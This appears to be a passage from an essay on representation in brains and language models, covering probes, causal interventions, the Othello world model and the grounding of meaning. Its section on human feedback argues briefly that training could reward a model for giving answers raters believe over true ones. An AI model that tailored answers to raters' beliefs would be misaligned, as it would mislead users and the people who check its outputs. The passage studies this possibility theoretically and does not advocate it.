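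To calculate intersection information, researchers find two quantities and take the smaller one, as *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* explains. One is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the activity have in common. The other is the information about the stimulus that the choice and the activity have in common. For our animal, this gives:

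| Feature | Information about the stimulus | Information about the choice | Intersection information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 bits | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| B | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.12 bits |

Intersection information correctly ranks A first, whereas someone looking for the best decoder would choose B. *MINT*, a software toolbox for such analyses, applies the measure to cells in the auditory cortex of mice that were telling tones apart without learning anything new.

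But the figure for B is not zero, even though the animal never uses B. B and the animal's choice both vary with the stimulus, so they share information about it, and the calculation doesn't distinguish this from reading. The trials on which A and B disagree are more revealing, because the animal's choice matches A on all of them. Still, an unrecorded third feature might be driving both A and the choice. To rule that out, an experimenter has to change A and see whether the choice changes with it.

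### Ten microamps in area MT

C. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome published an experiment of this kind in 1990. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes it and the work that led up to it.

Monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, and the rest appeared at random. After a second or two the patch vanished, and the monkey looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions the dots had moved in. It got a drink if it was right. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

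The researchers first damaged a small part of area MT with a toxin. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction in the affected part of its visual field. It still judged motion in the other half of its visual field, and the tilt of stationary stripes, as well as before. This shows that MT matters for seeing motion, but not what it contributes. As Newsome and colleagues point out, MT might only have kept another area active, and that area might have carried the signals about direction.

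They then recorded from 60 single cells in MT during the task. To compare a cell with the monkey, they had to invent a reader, a "decision element" that compares the cell's firing with that of a cell preferring the opposite direction and chooses the preferred direction of whichever cell fires more. For about three quarters of the cells, this imaginary reader needed between half and twice as many dots moving together as the monkey did. In one session it was correct 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% to do as well. The cells' firing contained the information, and a very simple mechanism could use it, which puts these cells at the second level.

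For the third level, the researchers passed a 10-microamp current through an electrode in MT on a random half of the trials. Cells that prefer the same direction lie together in MT, and the current was weak enough to directly excite only those within about a twelfth of a millimetre of the electrode. If the monkey's decision depends on these cells, it should report their preferred direction more often when the current is on.

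The current had a statistically significant effect on the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites across three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed choices towards the cells' preferred direction. In one session the effect was equivalent to making another 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and in another, 20.1%. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, found that such a current also changes how quickly a monkey decides.

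Two checks suggest that the monkey was responding to a signal about motion in a particular place. At two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the cells preferred opposite directions, the current pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. When the electrode was in a part of MT that serves a region of the visual field away from the dots, the effect was much weaker or disappeared.

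The current might instead have directly triggered an eye movement towards one of the lights. The researchers think this is very unlikely, partly because the eye movements differed widely from session to session and had no consistent relation to the direction of motion. A further check, suggested by Ward's test for a directive representation, would be to train a monkey to look left for upward motion, stimulate the cells that respond most to upward motion, then reverse the rule and stimulate them again. If the monkey now looked right, stimulating the same cells would have produced two different movements, which a direct trigger could not do.

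Even without that check, this is much better evidence of a reader than any amount of decoding. But the experiment doesn't identify the reader, and Newsome and colleagues leave open where in the brain the signals from MT turn into a decision. They also say that other areas may contribute to seeing motion, and the recovery of monkeys with brain damage supports this. One with a small injury recovered within a week, and one that had lost all of MT on one side partly recovered. The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the activity matters, since the current makes cells fire both more often and at different times.

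Other experiments have come closer to identifying the receiver. De-Wit and colleagues highlight one in which van Kerkoerle and others recorded from V1 and a later visual area, V4, at the same time. Signals from V1 to V4 were associated with fast rhythms, and signals from V4 to V1 with slow ones. When the experimenters induced fast activity in V1, activity in V4 increased, and inducing slow activity in V4 had a similar effect on V1. We therefore know which area sends each signal, which receives it, and something about what the receiver responds to. But each area both sends and receives, so V4 is the reader only relative to a particular signal.

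### Fifteen cells in a mouse

Researchers have known about place cells for decades, but until recently most of the evidence that animals use them was correlational. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues used light to switch on chosen place cells in mice performing a task.

Mice ran along a straight, two-metre virtual track shown on a display, with their heads clamped still under a microscope. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait for three seconds in an unmarked stretch of the track and lick at least three times. More than ten licks anywhere else ended the trial. The mice got it right about 61% of the time. The microscope recorded from around 600 cells per session, of which about 140 fired when the mouse was at particular places on the track.

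The experimenters then picked out one group of cells per session and stimulated it for a second as the mouse passed the middle of the track:

- When they chose cells that normally fire in the reward zone, the mouse licked more in the middle of the track, as if it had already arrived.
- When they chose cells that normally fire near the start, it did not lick more. It was more likely to run past the reward zone than in the sessions with reward-zone cells, and it sometimes stopped in the zone without licking in time.
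- When they chose cells that weren't place cells, licking did not increase, although more cells responded to the light than in the other sessions.

Only about 15 reward-zone cells responded in a typical session. The mouse licked more when more of these cells responded, but the total number of responding cells made no difference. So the effect depended on which cells fired, not just on how much extra activity there was. The light probably also excited some cells above or below the ones the experimenters could see, but that would not easily explain the difference between the groups.

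Other place cells may be part of what read those 15 cells. Stimulating place cells reduced the activity of some place cells that the light had not targeted, while stimulating other cells didn't have this effect. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the stimulated cells biased the whole map towards one location and quietened the cells that would have indicated the mouse's actual position on the track. After the stimulation ended, the preferred places of many cells had shifted towards the middle of the track. These effects make it hard to separate the map from its reader. The same cells can count as part of the map when we ask what guides the licking and as its reader when we ask what the 15 stimulated cells affect.

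The experiment is better evidence that the mouse uses these cells than of what they are about. The reward-zone cells might represent a location or the availability of sugar water, or they might be an instruction to lick. Any of these would explain why the mouse licked in the middle of the track. There is a little more evidence about the cells from the start of the track. If they were an instruction to run, stimulating them should have made the mouse run faster at that moment, but the researchers found no significant change in its average speed there. Its mistakes came later, which makes more sense if it had underestimated how far along it was.

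"How far along" is still ambiguous, as it was for the insect walking away from its nest. It could mean position on the track, distance run or time passed, and the mouse would overshoot in the same way whichever of these it had underestimated. An experimenter could test whether the cells correlate with position or distance run by changing how far the display moves with each step. If the cells' activity then followed the scenery rather than the number of steps, we could rule out distance run as the correlate. But correctly identifying what the cells correlate with might still not tell us what they are for.

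On Shea's account, the place cells are probably about position on the track in the display, because that position earned the mouse its sugar water and explains why it learned to lick there. A theory based on evolutionary history gives a stranger result. Place cells presumably helped the mouse's ancestors because they fired according to where the animal was. If the target is the actual location of the mouse's body, the map is wrong on every trial, including the rewarded ones, because the mouse stays under a microscope the whole time.

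## Does an artificial network use what a probe can read from it?

An experimenter who switches on 15 cells in a mouse can see only part of its brain, and probably excites some other cells by accident. Someone studying an artificial network can record every activation, set any of them to any value and rerun the same input. This should make it easier to find out whether anything in the network reads a given state. But many researchers began much as neuroscientists did, by training a separate program to read the activations.

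### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model has information about parts of speech. They run the model on sentences whose words people have labelled as nouns, verbs and so on, and train a probe to predict each label from the model's vector for that word. Training changes the probe's weights but not the model's. As in brain decoding, the researchers test the probe on examples that weren't in its training data.

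A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and outputs the label with the highest sum. A stronger probe is a small network with its own hidden units.

A strong probe may work out a property itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, the vector for "cat" might only identify the word, and the probe might learn from the labelled sentences that "cat" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors keep everything about the input, a strong enough probe with enough examples can learn any task. Such a probe is like the visual system beyond the retina, which can find cats in signals that no simple reader could use.

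To measure how much a probe can do alone, Hewitt and Liang invented *control tasks*. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a set of 45 tags for parts of speech. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random and used it whenever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

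| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags, and it could memorise most of the random tags. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

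*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags reflects the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Random tags still depend on the word they are assigned to, and a language model encodes the word's identity, so some of the accuracy on random tags may come from the model.

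A good control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were picking up more than position.

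*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, takes high selectivity as evidence that the model "genuinely encodes" the property. High selectivity may show that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it.

### An answer already in the prompt

Tests with random labels don't reveal every shortcut. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studied whether a language model choosing between two routes also represents the one it rejects. Each prompt described linked states with rewards at the ends of the routes, and the model answered only "A" or "B". A probe would then have to identify the last state on the rejected route.

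Before recording any activations, Sion checked whether a simple program could find the answer in the prompt. In all 300 pilot cases, the correct state was the one with the lowest reward listed in the prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by picking up traces of that number, even if the model had never followed the rejected route. Sion dropped this question and made the second state on the route the probe's target instead.

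The new probe had to choose among six candidates in each of two matched versions of a problem, and it got both right in 2.0% of 293 pairs. Independent guesses would get both right in 1/6 × 1/6, or 2.8%, and a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice did so in 19.5%. The probe's failure isn't good evidence that the model ignored the rejected route, because later checks showed that the probe's way of encoding the candidates was too crude to recover even some of the labels printed in the prompt.

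Sion then found another shortcut, identifying the state on the chosen route and inferring the other by elimination. With that shortcut blocked, a revised probe was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Like the later stages of the visual system, a language model adds no information about its input, but it can put that information into a more usable form. To show that a model has done so, researchers have to rule out that the probe converted the input information itself.

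### Taking information out

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should distinguish the information a state represents from the information later computations use. They recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later states or behaviour change as expected.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already done this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to detect a property such as part of speech in BERT's vectors, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to the stage of BERT that predicts words.

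Suppose a probe relies on the sum of two activations. Deleting that direction means subtracting the average of the two activations from each, so (3, 1) and (5, 3) both become (1, −1). This preserves the difference between the activations but removes all information about their original sum.

Any damage to a vector might harm BERT's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. With the original word visible to BERT, which makes the task easy, they found:

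| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Words correct before | Words correct after | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named thing | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

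Probes could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but BERT predicted words no worse without this information. Across all the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

The method worked less well for one other property, the grammatical relations between words. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions, after which BERT got only 7.1% of words right. Deleting 738 random directions reduced its accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the harm may have had nothing to do with grammar. Restoring the grammatical information raised accuracy only to 73.8%, which suggests that they had removed other information too.

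The finding about phrases also has caveats. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than random deletion did. They suggest that even when the word was visible, an earlier layer might have used the phrase boundaries before the information reached the stage they tested. The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still use the same property in another form.

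### A board that the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict the next move in a game. They trained it only on lists of moves, such as "E3", from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The model received no board, colours or rules, and nothing in its input showed that square C4 is next to B4.

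After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. On those unseen games, the copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong between 20.4% and 23.1% of the time, depending on the layer. Probes with a layer of hidden units were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The hidden units alone can't explain this accuracy, because the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on an untrained network.

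To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They gave the model part of a game and used the probe to read the board from its activations.
2. They chose one square and imagined its disc in the other colour, which changes which moves are legal.
3. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the imagined board. If *x* is the vector of activations and *L* measures how far the probe's report is from that board, each step replaces *x* with *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where α sets the size of the step.
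4. They let the model compute the next layer, and repeated the adjustment there and at every later layer, because information from the original board kept coming back from earlier positions in the game.
5. They compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the imagined board.

The predictions shifted towards the imagined board, although the input moves were unchanged. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network uses these states, because later processing responded to the edited states as it would to a different position.

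But describing the states as "black" or "white" was misleading, because the model encoded each disc as "mine" or "yours". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that a linear probe could read the board after all if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Some arithmetic explains why the first linear probes failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. Then the colour of the disc is

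*c* = *m* × *p*,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add *m* and *p* but can't multiply them, so it fails here for the same reason that a weighted sum couldn't find the cat from two cells. About 47% of squares were occupied in these games. A probe that knew which squares were occupied but guessed the colours would be wrong on half of them, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes did only slightly better than that.

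So the stronger probe was partly computing the colour itself, by combining whose disc it was with whose turn it was. The model didn't have to compute colour, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. The edits still worked because they didn't change whose turn it was, so switching a disc between white and black also switched it between "mine" and "yours". The successful interventions therefore supported the claim that the model used the state, but left researchers with the wrong idea of how the state encoded the board.

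*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since taken the question to a wider range of language models with new methods of probing.

### Swapping states between two inputs

The Othello edits used a probe to choose the new activations. An *interchange intervention* instead copies in activations that the network produced for another input. Atticus Geiger and co-authors made this the basis of *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

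Suppose a network receives four items and has to answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it should answer "no". One hypothesis is that it first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the results. We can test the first step with two inputs:

| | Left pair | Right pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
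| Base: A A B C | match | no match | no |
| Source: A B C C | no match | match | no |
| Left result from source, right result from base | no match | no match | yes |

The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations that supposedly store the result for the left pair. She then runs it on the base, replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer "yes". This is a demanding prediction, because the network answers "no" to both inputs without this replacement.

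She repeats this with many pairs of inputs. The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The result for the left pair may be spread over many units that also store other things, so researchers look for an *alignment map*, a reversible way of redescribing the activations in which the result has its own coordinates. Suppose the sum of two activations stores the result for the left pair, and their difference stores something else. If the base gives (3, 1) and the source gives (1, 5), the sums are 4 and 6, and the differences are 2 and −4. Combining the source's sum, 6, with the base's difference, 2, gives new activations of (4, 2). Neither input produced these activations, and swapping whole units would not have produced them either.

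In Geiger's method, a computer finds the map by starting with an arbitrary rotation of the activations and adjusting it until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The experimenter then scores the map on pairs of inputs not used in training.

### A match that is always available

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit the map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under certain assumptions, whichever algorithm we choose, there is a map on which the network matches it perfectly. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer could produce every possible output if its activations were set correctly, and that the network solves the task.

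Roughly, the proof works because each input produces its own vector of activations and every output can be produced by some vector. The first condition lets the map assign to each vector whatever values the algorithm would have at that point. The second lets the map turn each swapped combination of values into a vector that gives the required answer. As with Newman's objection to Russell, a match is guaranteed unless something restricts the map.

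Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They used another network, with reversible steps, as the map. On the matching task, after swaps in a network with random weights, the network's output matched the algorithm's more than 80% of the time.

They then tried language models from the Pythia family on a sentence-completion task. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then outputs the other person's name. With a powerful enough map, untrained models of every size tested matched this algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

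For the largest of these models, the most powerful map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With a linear map, the score followed the model's performance much more closely.

No part of an untrained network reads the giver's position, because training hasn't shaped any part to respond to it. The map supplies the missing organisation, just as a strong probe can supply knowledge of grammar. Changing the activations and observing the output doesn't by itself remove the problem that made probes hard to interpret.

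### Which maps should count?

Early work on causal abstraction swapped whole units, which assumes that each unit or group of units stores its own variable. Sutter and colleagues say that most of the evidence for this assumption is indirect. Geiger's later method allowed rotations, which assumes that networks encode information along straight directions. Many findings fit this assumption, but several studies have found information encoded in other ways.

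One reason to prefer linear maps is that units respond to weighted sums, so a single unit in the next layer could pick up anything stored along one direction. This argument is stronger than the similar one about brain scans, because the unit does receive these activations. However, a linear map can miss information that a later layer uses if that information becomes linear only after several more steps. Even a linear map may also partly learn the task itself, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes got higher scores with linear maps than the network got on the task.

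Another option is to prefer simple maps and accept a more complicated one only if it greatly improves the score. Researchers have proposed similar compromises for probes, but nobody has found a principled rule for how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, so the choice depends on the researcher.

A stricter test is to try the map on new material. Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, and it scored low. A map that finds where the model tracks who gave the mango should also work when the people are called Tom and Anna. This test seems the best of the restrictions because it doesn't assume how a network stores information. But a map could still pass by learning a general solution to the task, and the result may depend on how researchers separate old material from new.

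Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, choose the map without a hypothesis about the algorithm. They expect a network to store mutually exclusive possibilities, such as the previous word being "the" or "a", in one group of dimensions, and to store independent facts in other groups at right angles to it. Their method therefore rotates the activations to bring every example as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each group of dimensions.

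Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in places where earlier research had worked out what information the model passes along. If a group of dimensions stores one piece of information, swapping that group should have a large effect and swapping the others little. They measured how unequal the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all groups have equal effects, and approaches 1 if a single group among many has all the effect. The average score over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation.

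This method considers only rotations, so it still relies on the assumption about straight directions. But it never adjusts the map to produce the right answers, so the map can't have learned the task the way Sutter's did.

### From relevance to role

Hu and colleagues distinguish two conclusions an experimenter might draw if she restricts the map sensibly and a swap still works. She might conclude that the state is *causally relevant*, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, or that she has identified its *causal role*, which is what the state contributes to the computation. Causal relevance is much easier to show.

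In *StateSwap*, for example, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models multiple-choice questions in two ways. One prompt asked which options were right, and the other asked which were wrong. Both ended with the same meaningless symbol, and the researchers swapped the activations at this symbol between the two prompts, over a range of layers. After the swap, one model's accuracy with the first prompt rose from 77.1% to 80.3% on a Chinese medical exam, but only from 65.5% to 66.5% on a set of general questions.

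The models' answers therefore depended on the activations at the symbol. But the swap replaced the whole vector, so it could have transferred a preference for an option, the wording of the instruction or several things at once. Unlike the experiment with matching pairs, this one didn't start from an algorithm that predicted the answer after each swap, so it doesn't show what was transferred.

The rest of a system may also react to an intervention. Hu and colleagues mention that zebra finches stop singing at once if an experimenter silences a certain brain area, yet their singing recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The immediate effect seems to be due partly to disruption of other circuits. In language models, the opposite problem can occur. When researchers remove one component, later ones sometimes make up for part of the loss, so a component that the model normally uses may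 appear unimportant. This is another reason to be cautious about concluding that BERT did not need phrase boundaries.

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to identify a component's role by stating what operation it performs and predicting where changing it should and shouldn't have effects. In the matching task, for example, changing the result for the left pair should change the final comparison but not the result for the right pair. If an experiment confirmed both predictions, researchers would have a fairly specific description of what the later part of the network reads.

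### One state for many tasks

In the signalling game, the receiver always made the same turn in response to state A, so it was hard to say whether A was a signal or just a link in a chain. A state that different processes can use for different purposes is a better candidate for a separate representation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report finding such states in Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

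According to one theory of consciousness, the brain makes a small part of its information available for speech, reasoning and many other processes at once, while most of its work goes on separately. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude using the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a process would change if each input changed slightly. The lens measures the average effect of activations on the model's eventual output across many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the *J-space*. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) notes that it lies in a band of intermediate layers.

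According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

This is the most promising evidence so far of a state that is distinct from what reads it. The state for "France" leads to different words depending on whether the question is about, say, a capital or a currency. If it led only to "Paris", we could treat it as one stage in producing that word. The evidence doesn't show how many readers there are. Separate circuits might look up capitals and currencies, or a single mechanism might combine the state with the question.

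The lens selects states by their effect on the model's words, so it was bound to find states that can affect what the model says. It is more informative that these states also play a part in reasoning the model doesn't write down, since the lens didn't select them for that. The main study comes from the company that makes the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* attempts to reproduce a small example on an openly available model, but showing that other models share states among tasks in the same way would take a much larger study.

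The results with the J-space blocked also suggest that the separation problem may have different answers for different parts of one network. Claude's grammar may depend on states that each have a single fixed effect. If so, the line between representation and reader could be as arbitrary for these states as it was for the light-sensitive cell and the muscle.

### Why a swap doesn't name the target

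A good intervention can show that a later part of a network depends on a state, and even which differences in the state affect that part, but it can't show what the state is about. The matching task could concern the colours of four lamps or the pitches of four musical notes, just as Egan's subtraction works for a hand or a ship. If the numbers were the same, every swap would have the same effect.

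Swaps also cannot separate two properties that always go together in the inputs, like Fodor's flies and specks. If lamps of the same colour always came from the same factory, "same colour" and "same factory" would predict the same answer after every swap. An experimenter could find out which property the state follows by testing lamps of the same colour from different factories. But the state would also follow the voltages in the camera that recorded the lamps, so the distality problem would remain.

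Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction among its activations, and for something outside it, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. They recommend distinguishing the vehicle (the thing inside the network) from its content (what it represents), and treating what fixes the content as a separate question. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter changes the vehicle and names its content in a hypothesis. A high score shows only that the vehicle behaves as something with that content should.

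The same is true of the Othello model. Editing the state for a square changes the predicted moves, so something in the model reads it. But the moves already played determine who owns each disc, so the state also carries information about the list of moves. We would expect the edit to have the same effect whether the state is about the board or about the list of moves. To decide which it is about, we would have to say what the state is for, perhaps by looking at what training rewarded, which was predicting the next item in a list.

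## Are a language model's states about the world or about text?

The Othello network learned only from lists of moves, much as a language model learns from ordinary writing. Suppose a state in a language model is active whenever a passage concerns horses. The state might be about horses, the word "horse", or the things people tend to write about horses. On a functional theory, which of these it is about depends on what training shaped the state to do.

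In *pre-training*, the main stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then changes the weights to make the actual next word more probable. One way to measure the error is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. If the text is "She put the saddle on the" and the next word is "horse", the error is 2 bits if the model gave "horse" a probability of 0.25, and 1 bit if it gave it 0.5. The calculation uses only the text and the model's probabilities, and doesn't compare the text with real horses. If a story in the training data has a horse with six legs, the procedure makes "six" more probable.

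### Horses, words and writers

The word "horse" is the easiest candidate to rule out. If the state is also active for "mare", for the French "cheval", and for a passage that describes a horse without naming it, no single word explains when it is active.

It is harder to decide whether the state is about horses or about people's writing, because the two are correlated in most of the text a model receives. On Shea's theory, a state is about the thing whose correlation with it explains success at a task without relying on a further correlation. Here the task is to predict text. A correlation between the state and a pattern in people's writing explains success directly, while a correlation with horses explains it only if we add that people's writing reflects what horses are like. So the theory seems to favour the view that the state is about the writing.

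Someone who thinks the state is about horses could reply that text about horses varies so much that a model might predict it better by keeping track of what horses are like than by storing strings of words. Keeping track of horses would then be a means of predicting text, but it could also be the state's function. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though pumping is a means of getting oxygen to the muscles.

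This reply is weakest where writers are wrong. Suppose most people write that horses sleep only standing up, when they also lie down. A state that tracked how horses sleep would predict this text worse than one that tracked what people write about it, so training would tend to shift the state toward what people write. Pre-training therefore favours states that track the facts about horses only to the extent that writers get them right.

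### A dictionary, an octopus and a recording

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who use them. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. To illustrate it, he imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters, never to the things the words refer to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that neural networks face the same problem, although they compute with vectors instead of symbols.

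In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The story therefore has to support the worry even if the octopus is never found out.

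People use "grounding" for several things, and some of them don't explain what makes a state about something. A model might connect its state for "horse" to images and movements, to other words, to a store of facts, or to an understanding it shares with the person it is talking to. But we can then ask what makes those further states about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only *referential grounding*, whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents, answers that question.

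To show that senses alone don't provide this connection, they imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers collect recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network would connect the word "horse" with the look of a horse and the movements of riding one. But it would still predict recordings of other beings' dealings with the world, as a language model predicts their writing.

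A match in structure isn't enough either. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB values, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. GPT-3 then did well at giving the values for other colour names. Its states for colour words may therefore have nearly the same layout as the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this evidence but agree with Newman and his successors that such matches are too easy to find to settle what the states are about.

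They look instead for the two things that most theories of content require, which are information about an object and a history that gives the state the function of carrying that information. For the information, they appeal to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. On this view, a language model is one more link in such a chain. This seems right about information, since a signal can carry information about its distant causes through any number of reliable steps. But a chain that runs from horses through writers to text also carries information about the writers, so the history has to determine which of these the state is about.

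### What human feedback adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the *proximate* function of a language model, which is to predict the next word, from any *ultimate* function that it serves by doing so. Their main candidate for a source of ultimate functions is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a further stage of training that engineers use to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. It works as follows:

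1. Engineers choose a set of prompts, some of which are factual questions with one true answer.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt.
3. People rank the answers by norms such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness.
4. The engineers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict how people would rank any answer.
5. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

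Whether an answer about horses is true depends on horses. If this stage of training favours true answers, the model acquires the function of producing them, and a false answer is a failure by a standard outside language. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) apply the argument to internal states, claiming that states that help the model give true answers persist through the further training because of the information they carry about the world. This doesn't require the model to be accurate, just as the field mouse's alarm can be about hawks even if crows usually set it off.

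The weak point is the third step, because raters can rank answers only by what they believe. If they think that horses sleep only standing up, the procedure favours that false answer. A model that produced answers raters believe would get the same reward as one that produced true answers wherever the raters are right, and more reward wherever they are wrong. One can reply that the raters were told to rank answers by truth, and that an answer usually won because it was true. Using people's intentions to explain what a machine's states are about is not circular, provided that something else explains the intentions. But relying on the instructions means no longer explaining the target by what training actually favoured.

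A second difficulty is that the state for horses existed before the raters saw any answers. The further training may simply not have affected it, in which case its survival is little evidence of what it is for. To show that feedback gave the state a function, researchers would have to show that the state helped produce the answers raters preferred and that the training strengthened or preserved it for that reason.

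Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. In the colour experiment, an answer is right only if the numbers fit the colour. However, the weights don't change while a model responds to a prompt, and GPT-3 got no feedback on whether its answers were right, so it is hard to call this a history of success. They also think pre-training alone might be enough for games such as Othello, where keeping track of the board is the best way to predict moves. This case is stronger than the one for horses because the program that generated the training games never made an illegal move, so the model had no mistaken writers to imitate. For the same reason, the lists of moves always fit the board, so training never separated the two.

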